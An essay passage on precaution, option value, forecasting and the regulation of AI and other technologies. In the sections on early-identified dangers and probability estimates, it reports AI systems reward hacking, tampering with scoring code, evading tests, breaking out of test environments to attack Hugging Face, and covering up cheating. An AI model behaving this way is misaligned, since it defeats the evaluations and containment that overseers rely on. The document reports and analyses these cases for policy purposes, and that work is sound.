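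The dilemma is also less severe when engineers can build precaution into the whole system. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of the dilemma, yet Parson considers the safety record of civilian reactors a remarkable success. Engineers can't calculate every route to an accident, but they can add several independent safeguards. There are few reactors, technically competent organisations run them, and almost nobody opposes strict control. The estimate Parson uses is that even Chernobyl will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that some countries still have no sound way to dispose of the most dangerous waste.

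Scientific research is the third favourable case. When biologists began to combine DNA from different species in the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism might spread out of control, and nobody could calculate the chance. But public agencies paid for much of the research and the scientists knew one another, so the scientists could pause, discuss the danger, and resume with stricter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson admits that this might show good judgment or just good luck.

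The dilemma is most severe when scientists discover a new way for something to cause harm, as they did in the 1970s with refrigerant gases and the ozone layer. It is also severe when the harm depends mainly on how people use and respond to a technology. Smartphones affect road safety and teenagers' relationships in ways that an engineer couldn't have found by testing the phone. Finally, some technologies are hard even to define, and Parson includes artificial intelligence among them. A law on "AI" may cover a harmless spam filter and miss a dangerous program that its developer calls something else.

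Frontier AI now has some of the features that make nuclear power easier to control. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they do it in enormous data centres that inspectors could find. Frontier AI should therefore be easier to control than AI in general, at least until a developer publishes a model's weights. The political conditions are worse than for nuclear power, though, because reactor operators broadly accept strict control and AI developers disagree about it.

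Parson recommends studying speculative dangers in a disciplined way and being willing to impose more control than may prove necessary. Legislators would let technically competent agencies tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as the agencies learned more. This would move some power from elected representatives to experts, and companies would need a way to challenge the experts' decisions. Collingridge's own answer was to develop technologies in small steps and keep them flexible, so that people could learn quickly and correct mistakes easily.

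Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic didn't push for strict rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers of AI would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing and wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, as regulators can with aircraft. Starting with disclosure is sensible if it produces the evidence in time, but Amodei worries that the policies governments are now adopting are at least a year behind the technology. Compulsory testing would also be easier for a company that already tests its models extensively than for a new competitor.

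### The value of waiting

Delay has drawbacks, but it is also valuable if people learn something in the meantime and would otherwise make a choice they can't reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land. A developer can build on a valley next year if it turns out to have little ecological value, but can't restore the valley after building on it. The developer should therefore count the loss of the choice to preserve the valley against building now, even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

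A small example shows when this favours delay. A company has a product that would yield 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. If it is, the harm costs 150 and nobody can reverse it. Releasing the product now is worth

10 + 10 − 10% × 150 = 5.

Suppose that the company can instead wait for one period, during which researchers find out for certain whether the product is harmful. The company gives up the first 10. It then releases the product only if it is safe, so waiting is worth

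90% × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better, although releasing the product now would also be profitable on average.

Now suppose that the company can withdraw a harmful product after one period, which limits the harm to 20. Releasing it now has a 90% chance of yielding 20, and a 10% chance of yielding 10 and then costing 20. It is worth

90% × 20 + 10% × (10 − 20) = 17.

Waiting is still worth 9, so the company should go ahead.

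In the last case, the harm is irreversible and only a release can reveal it, so the company learns nothing by waiting. If it then released the product for the one remaining period, it would expect to gain 10 and lose 15, so it would do better to abandon the product. Waiting is therefore worth 0, compared with 5 for releasing now.

| Harm | How people learn about it | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
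| Irreversible, costs 150 | Research during the wait | 5 | 9 |
| Stopped at a cost of 20 | Research during the wait | 17 | 9 |
| Irreversible, costs 150 | Only by release | 5 | 0 |

Real research finds some problems and misses others. In the irreversible case, waiting is better than releasing the product immediately only if the research would detect more than about 71% of harmful products. To justify a delay, a company should therefore have a test in mind that is likely to find the problem. It could also release the product to a tenth of its customers. If that were enough to reveal any harm, and both the profit and the damage were a tenth as large, the plan would be worth 8.6, nearly as much as waiting for perfect research. It also works for harms that appear only in use.

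### Two models of AI adoption

Economists disagree about whether governments should slow AI down, partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't go back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

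A sector should switch when

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is 1%. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and its yearly damage would range from one to five times what a sector produces. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

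The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, no sector should switch for roughly 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8%, the safest sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Faster improvement delays full adoption because the possible damage grows faster too, and because the benefits grow so quickly over the long run that waiting a few years hardly reduces their total value. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the technology would still do more good than harm after a disaster, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

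These delays are long partly because the illustration assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so people lose very little by ignoring it for the first decade. If it were 50% more productive from the start and improved by 2.6% a year, then under the same formula about one sector in nine should adopt it immediately, and the rest within 30 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are very uncertain. Their finding that the safest sectors should adopt first is more useful than the specific delays.

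Companies left to themselves may not follow that order. A social media platform may profit from AI that spreads disinformation, while the public bears most of the damage. A tax on all use of AI would slow adoption in every sector, but it wouldn't change which sectors adopted it first. A government could instead let low-risk sectors use AI freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until people were more confident that it was safe.

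The economist Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that much of this caution depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about harms as time passes, however few of them use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm becomes visible only through use, and wider use makes it more likely that someone will notice.

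Suppose an AI product yields a benefit of 10 each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 30 each period. A regulator who could never learn more should allow it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If one period of full use would reveal any harm, and companies could then withdraw the product, the regulator should allow it if that chance is below one in two. Between those limits, the regulator expects a loss in the first period but accepts it in order to learn whether the product is harmful.

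Gans works out how each kind of learning should change the speed of early adoption, compared with the case where the regulator can't learn. An optimistic regulator expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimistic one expects the opposite.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
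| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Under both models, an optimist should therefore be careful when adoption is irreversible. The models differ most on what a pessimist should do. If people can learn only by using AI, a pessimist who waits will stay ignorant, so a limited release may be worthwhile even though it is likely to do some lasting damage.

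The better assumption depends on the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses before AI is in wide use, and that seems right for hacking, which testers can measure on a practice network. Gans points out that laboratories work less well when the effects depend on human behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people treat one another after years of use. An experiment meant to let people learn safely can also harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment.

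In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is equally reassuring whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. This is a further weakness, because it makes little sense for accidents that can happen only when the technology is used. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. For most of AI's everyday harms, such experiments seem better than a general delay or an immediate release to everyone, but they are much less suitable for a disaster that would spread beyond the experiment.

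### Mosca's inequality and the race to replace encryption

A regulator or company that knows roughly when a danger will arrive can count backwards to find when it has to start. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician who works on quantum computing, proposed a simple test for encryption. An organisation is already too late if

X + Y > Z,

where X is the number of years its data has to stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to move to safer encryption, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the encryption it uses now.

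Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and expects an attack to become possible in 12 years. The secrecy period plus the time needed for the change (X + Y) is 15 years, three more than the hospital has, so it should have started three years ago. The last records it sends with the old encryption, at the end of year 5, have to stay secret until year 15, but an attacker could read them from year 12. Records sent between years 2 and 5 would also be exposed too early, though by less time. If the hospital can change its systems in 2 years instead of 5, it will finish just in time.

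This is a threat even though the attack doesn't exist yet, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, warned on December 2, 2026 that adversaries were already doing this. A hospital that waits for the first successful attack can protect its future messages, but not the ones already copied.

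For years the main threat was a large quantum computer, which could solve some of the mathematical problems that protect data online. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. Before the latest warnings, Cloudflare and Google were aiming to finish switching to it by 2029, and quantum.security reports that over 65% of the human traffic on Cloudflare's network already used post-quantum encryption. Official targets have been later. Arab News reports that American and British officials are aiming for the start of 2031, while Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that British guidance gives large organisations until 2035 to finish.

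AI has made Z harder to estimate. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, during tests of models it had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, so they had existed all along. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They told the government promptly and are keeping their methods secret.

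Both companies also brought forward their target for completing their own move to post-quantum cryptography, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. In Mosca's terms, they have cut Y from several years to less than seven months. They could do little about Z beyond restricting access to their findings and adding safeguards to their models. They pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research.

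Even a move this fast can't protect every secret. If data has to stay secret for 10 years and an attack becomes possible in 8, the organisation is too late even if Y is zero, because someone may already have copied what it sent yesterday. It can still avoid adding to the problem by protecting its longest-lasting secrets first and leaving messages that will be worthless in six months until later.

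One objection is that a hasty move could replace one weak system with another. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts thought the attack fell far short of breaking either standard in practice. Still, cryptographers come to trust an algorithm by repeatedly failing to break it, so waiting has option value here too.

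That value has to be large to justify leaving data under encryption that attackers may soon be able to break. The experts MeriTalk cites recommend moving faster and building systems so that their algorithms are easy to change again, a property engineers call crypto-agility. If the hospital had built its systems this way and could replace its encryption in one year, X + Y would be 11. That is less than 12, so it could wait another year for better evidence about the new algorithms.

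Some equipment can't be made agile after purchase. Many devices use a digital signature to check that their built-in software is genuine, and the NSA warns that the part that does the checking may be difficult or impossible to update. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency issued its advice ahead of a January 1 deadline under its own encryption rules. If a ministry buys such a device without post-quantum protection, plans to use it for 15 years, and an attack arrives in year 12, it can secure the remaining three years only by buying a replacement.

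## Can risks be identified in advance?

The case for acting early assumes that someone can identify the danger in advance. The hospital that had to replace its encryption knew that an attacker might one day read its records, and had an estimate of when. Identifying a hazard, estimating how likely it is to cause harm and predicting when the harm will happen are separate tasks, and a forecaster may do well at one and badly at the others. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption most widely used online, but more than thirty years later experts still disagree about when anyone will build one.

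### False alarms about older technologies

Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature, interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books, including one by Wildavsky.

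They then compared each case with current science. They looked for conclusions from international expert panels, then from national bodies if there were none, and read the journals if they found neither. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the activity didn't pose that danger.

Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and in 1977 it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. The fourth case was the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged mountain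 forests in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner thought the science was still unsettled in another third. The rest included scares that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and cases where removing one danger would have created another.

Four out of 88 doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms, because that would require counting all precautionary rules, including the ones nobody complained about. The unsettled cases also lower the figure, since they count toward the 88 but can't count toward the four. Among only the real risks (about 29) and the four false alarms, roughly one in eight alarms was false.

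Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the same count six years earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected sharply that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's cautious assumption as a measurement. If Cox is right, some of the 29 belong with the unsettled cases and the share of false alarms is higher. A critique published by Cambridge Network adds that the definition excludes scares on which no regulator acted. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the vaccine scare was still a failure of foresight, even though health agencies rightly ignored it.

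The choice of cases in the European Environment Agency's wider project also favours precaution. Hansen and Tickner's chapter belongs to the two-volume series *Late lessons from early warnings*, which is mostly about ignored dangers. The agency counts only five of the 34 case studies as examples of precautionary action. An editor who starts from a known disaster can nearly always find someone who predicted it, but will miss equally confident warnings that proved wrong. While preparing the first volume, the editors did ask industry for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

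A fairer method is to start from the warnings. With a generation of hindsight, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University judged 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. At that rate, a measure that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would exceed about 1.7 times the measure's cost.

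Mazur also found that warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government official or a campaign group, and if no other health scares were in the news at the time. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson was an exception. She attacked the pesticide DDT as a journalist, soon after several other health scares, and was right about the harm to wildlife.

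Well-informed people can get a forecast wrong, as some experts did in 1976 when they expected a swine flu epidemic that never came. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed at least 40 million people. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so some experts expected another in 1977. Others believed deadly strains returned every sixty or seventy years. It also seemed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, though doctors could easily have missed strains that infected a few people and died out. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but colleagues thought distribution would then take too long.

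The virus and the crop disease were real hazards, but the government was wrong about whether and when they would return. Only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involved mistakes about whether something was dangerous at all.

### Two AI dangers that people named early

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of ways in which AI systems might cause accidents. One was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job. Their example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.

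Later that year, OpenAI described an AI system that did this in a video game. It was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles instead, hitting the same targets for points. Language models now do something similar with more skill. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in less than 1% of attempts.

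The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, said that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating. The journal is sceptical of predictions that AI will destroy humanity, which makes its account useful evidence.

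*Concrete Problems* was therefore right about the hazard and how it would arise. It didn't say how often models would cheat or when this would matter. Nobody could have done so, probably because the frequency depends heavily on the task even for a finished model, as METR's two rates show.

AI-enabled cyberattacks have a similar history. In 2018, a group of 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper and therefore more common. They expected AI to automate skilled work, such as writing a fraudulent email tailored to one victim. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the problem is.

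The researchers had written about people deliberately misusing AI, but no criminal was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. People had predicted that models would cheat and that AI would be good at hacking. It was harder to foresee that a company would encounter both at once while testing its own models.

### A premature warning and a neglected one

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the largest version. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and fraudulent emails. It released smaller versions first and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people remember the warning as a false alarm.

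OpenAI raised a false alarm about GPT-2, but it had identified a real hazard several years early. According to Bengio and colleagues, scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content are now well documented, although there is still little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Delaying GPT-2's release in 2019 may also have given other people time to prepare, but nobody can know what would have happened without the delay.

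Other warnings went further, predicting that synthetic text would destroy democratic institutions on its own. The philosopher Seth Lazar criticises these predictions in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He groups them with earlier claims that the internet was bound to trap people in "echo chambers", where they would hear only opinions like their own. In both cases, forecasters assumed that a possible effect of the technology would happen.

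Lazar calls this mistake technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects on society from its properties alone. The effects also depend on laws, markets and habits, and on users who find purposes the designers never imagined. Lazar thinks much of the theory of extinction risk from AI is deterministic too, because it concludes that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of what the world it enters is like. Some of those who warn of extinction would reply that a sufficiently capable system could overcome any institution, but they have to support that claim about the system's power separately.

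Chatbots have also caused a kind of harm that got little attention beforehand. Some users become deeply attached to them, and American legislators have begun to write liability laws partly in response to suicides. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* concerned a user's emotional attachment to a machine. Yet the hazard was visible in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot he had written. A researcher looking for faults in the software would probably have missed the hazard, because the software was working as intended.

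### Lazar's case for looking ahead

Despite these failures, Lazar argues that people should try to anticipate AI's effects. Waiting is a poor plan if a technology is improving quickly, discoveries can soon reach the whole of society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though how fast it spreads is the most disputed. New models can reach billions of people through software they already use, but organisations may take years to change how they work.

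To avoid determinism, Lazar proposes that analysts suppose that a plausible extension of today's AI exists, hold today's institutions roughly fixed, and ask which hazards and opportunities would follow. This is a narrower task than predicting how the world will turn out. Lazar calls the range of futures that people can reasonably study this way the "technological horizon".

An analyst can identify a risk from AI agents that shop and book travel for people without knowing whether the agents will be common by 2028. If a few large platforms supply them, those platforms will have more power over their customers, and a regulator can start thinking about that now. Lazar believes this kind of analysis may even be possible for AI capable of transforming every part of society, because the same few companies would probably build it from similar technology. This argument is weaker if progress is fast,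 because a forecast that assumes institutions stay the same is least reliable when AI is changing them.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Lazar's example is software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Researchers showed early on that such systems could discriminate against minorities, proposed remedies, and argued against using the worst systems. The harm has so far been smaller than a reader of their papers might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers some of the credit. This is plausible but hard to prove, because an exaggerated warning would also have been followed by less harm than expected. To tell the two apart, one would need to find companies that ignored the warnings and see whether their systems discriminated more.

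### Forecasts of when

A regulator who plans backwards from the expected date of a danger needs to know whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The largest errors came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

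| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
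| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's but still too low, and Todd gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the early scores. On a test like FrontierMath, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that keeps doubling can become a high one within a few years.

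This is one writer's scoring of a fairly short period, and many of the measures rose together because the same models improved on all of them. But other forecasters have made the same mistake. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra predicted that growth in computing power would drive AI progress, and put human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra was right about the mechanism but set the date about twenty years too late. More recently, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

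Forecasts of AI's effects on society have often been wrong in the other direction, overestimating the change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists is expected to keep growing. Hinton now says that hospitals did more scans as they became cheaper, and that radiologists do much besides reading them. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to patients. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues more generally that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the job losses and rapid economic growth have yet to appear. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

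Test scores can also exaggerate what AI does at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that, in real research, AI can handle only much shorter tasks than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could usually complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Such a gap is to be expected, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

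A regulator can adjust for both kinds of error. A danger that requires only a capable model and one person who wants to misuse it, such as a new hacking method, will probably arrive sooner than most forecasters expect. One that depends on thousands of employers reorganising their work will probably arrive later than they expect. If the median forecast puts a hacking capability three years away, a regulator would be prudent to have the safeguard ready in half that time.

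### Estimating the probability

Engineers can estimate the chance of a battery fire by counting past fires, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to count. Nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 5% is more accurate than one who says 20%. Breakthrough Journal criticises the assumptions behind seemingly precise probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and would rather examine the specific routes by which one could happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, avoids probabilities. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) explains that the OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030 range from stagnation to acceleration, and that the OECD says current evidence can't rule any of them out. A government therefore can't tell from this work which scenario deserves the most money.

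Better forecasting may eventually help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Forecasters in these contests mostly predict whether something will happen, but a legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the chance of harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that researchers are still working out how much it has improved.

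Developers try to reduce the uncertainty by testing their models. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models without ever accusing a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(10% × 20%) ÷ (10% × 20% + 90%) = 2.2%.

Now suppose that most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 20% of them. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 8.2%, so the developer has learned very little. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reliable testing before release harder.

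Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses such evidence to assess the chance that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, causes a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects all their behaviour. It also argues that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities or behaviour could change suddenly as they grow.

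In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

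Their review was also limited, as it was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Their reassurance depends on what the models can't do, so it stops holding as the models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

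Even harm that has already happened is difficult to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins by its models found three but overlooked a set of records from tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth case in those records. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Because a developer can miss a real break-in in its own records, it should not be too confident in its estimates of how likely future ones are.

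### How much evidence should a law need?

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Legislators who act too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected when serious harm occurs.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors emphasised the danger of acting on weak evidence. They argued that a law should rest on a scientific understanding of a risk and of how to reduce it. Experts disagree about AI partly because much of the evidence is missing, so Bommasani and his co-authors wanted companies to disclose more and researchers to monitor AI's effects on society. They particularly wanted studies of how much danger AI adds beyond what people can already do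 with a search engine. Governments could decide in advance which findings would lead to which policies, so that they wouldn't have to restart the debate each time.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this way of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), warning that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research. The evidence is also biased, because AI companies decide which of their results to publish and because harms that have happened before are easier to study than unprecedented ones. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted governments to begin with laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, and protection for employees who reveal problems.

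Hansen and Tickner found that some older industries used the same tactic, recruiting respected scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of their products. The other problem is access to information. METR's reviews show that outsiders could assess Anthropic's models properly only because Anthropic gave them information it didn't have to share.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want disclosure and monitoring, and Bommasani and Casper both belong to the group that wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is missing. Bommasani's side is right that a law can do harm if nobody understands the problem it is meant to solve. But waiting is also a decision, and governments have no better evidence that it is safe.

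Waiting may also make a good measure useless. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with an epidemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they understand the disease, closing the border may achieve very little. The comparison fits a harm that spreads by itself or a model whose weights anyone can copy. It fits less well for a chatbot on a company's own servers, which the company can correct later.

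Many rules don't depend on a prediction as precise as Hinton's about radiologists, so Townhall goes too far when it takes his mistake as a reason for legislators not to regulate on the basis of predictions. A law that makes developers report break-ins by their agents requires only that someone has identified the hazard. A numerical limit on the chance of a catastrophe also requires a method of estimating that chance, which developers don't yet have. A ban that takes effect in 2029 requires a forecast of when the danger will arise, and the forecasts of the past two years give little reason to trust one.

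AI companies have already taken precautions based only on identifying a hazard. In 2025, several of them tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, even though nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely such an attack was or when it might come.

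## What early action costs, and the case for resilience

Safeguards have drawbacks even when the danger is real. As Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), a developer that removes knowledge of virology from a model to stop terrorists may also hinder students and scientists who fight diseases. Early action can also delay useful products, target the wrong danger, protect large companies from competition, and give decision-makers too much power. These drawbacks strengthen the case for trial and error made by Wildavsky and the advocates of permissionless innovation, but better rules can avoid some of the drawbacks.

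### Benefits that arrive late

The American drug law of 1962 gives a rough idea of the losses delay can cause. After it passed, approvals fell from 46.2 new drugs a year to 15.7. If companies would otherwise have kept up the earlier pace, about 305 fewer drugs reached patients in the following decade.

Critics of the law can count all 305 as lost treatments, while defenders can answer that the drop is partly a sign of success, because Congress wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market. If half of the drugs approved under the old rules were useless, patients gained 231 useful drugs in a decade under those rules and at most 157 under the new ones, a loss of at least 74. For there to have been no loss of useful drugs, about two-thirds or more of the earlier ones must have been worthless. This calculation treats the whole decline as an effect of the law, although companies may also have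 been running out of easy discoveries, and it leaves out any disasters the law prevented.

Rules can also speed up a technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of small drones in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Until 2016 it was unclear how American liability law applied to these drones. The Federal Aviation Administration then set clear requirements, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Part of that rise may just be people complying with the new rules, but a company is more likely to invest in drones if it knows what the law requires.

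Governments also worry that delay will let a rival country get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the usual response the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safeguards and dominating AI. But a country gains little security from being first to build a system it can't control. Abiri accepts that AI threatens national security and thinks the threat calls for stronger rules.

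### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

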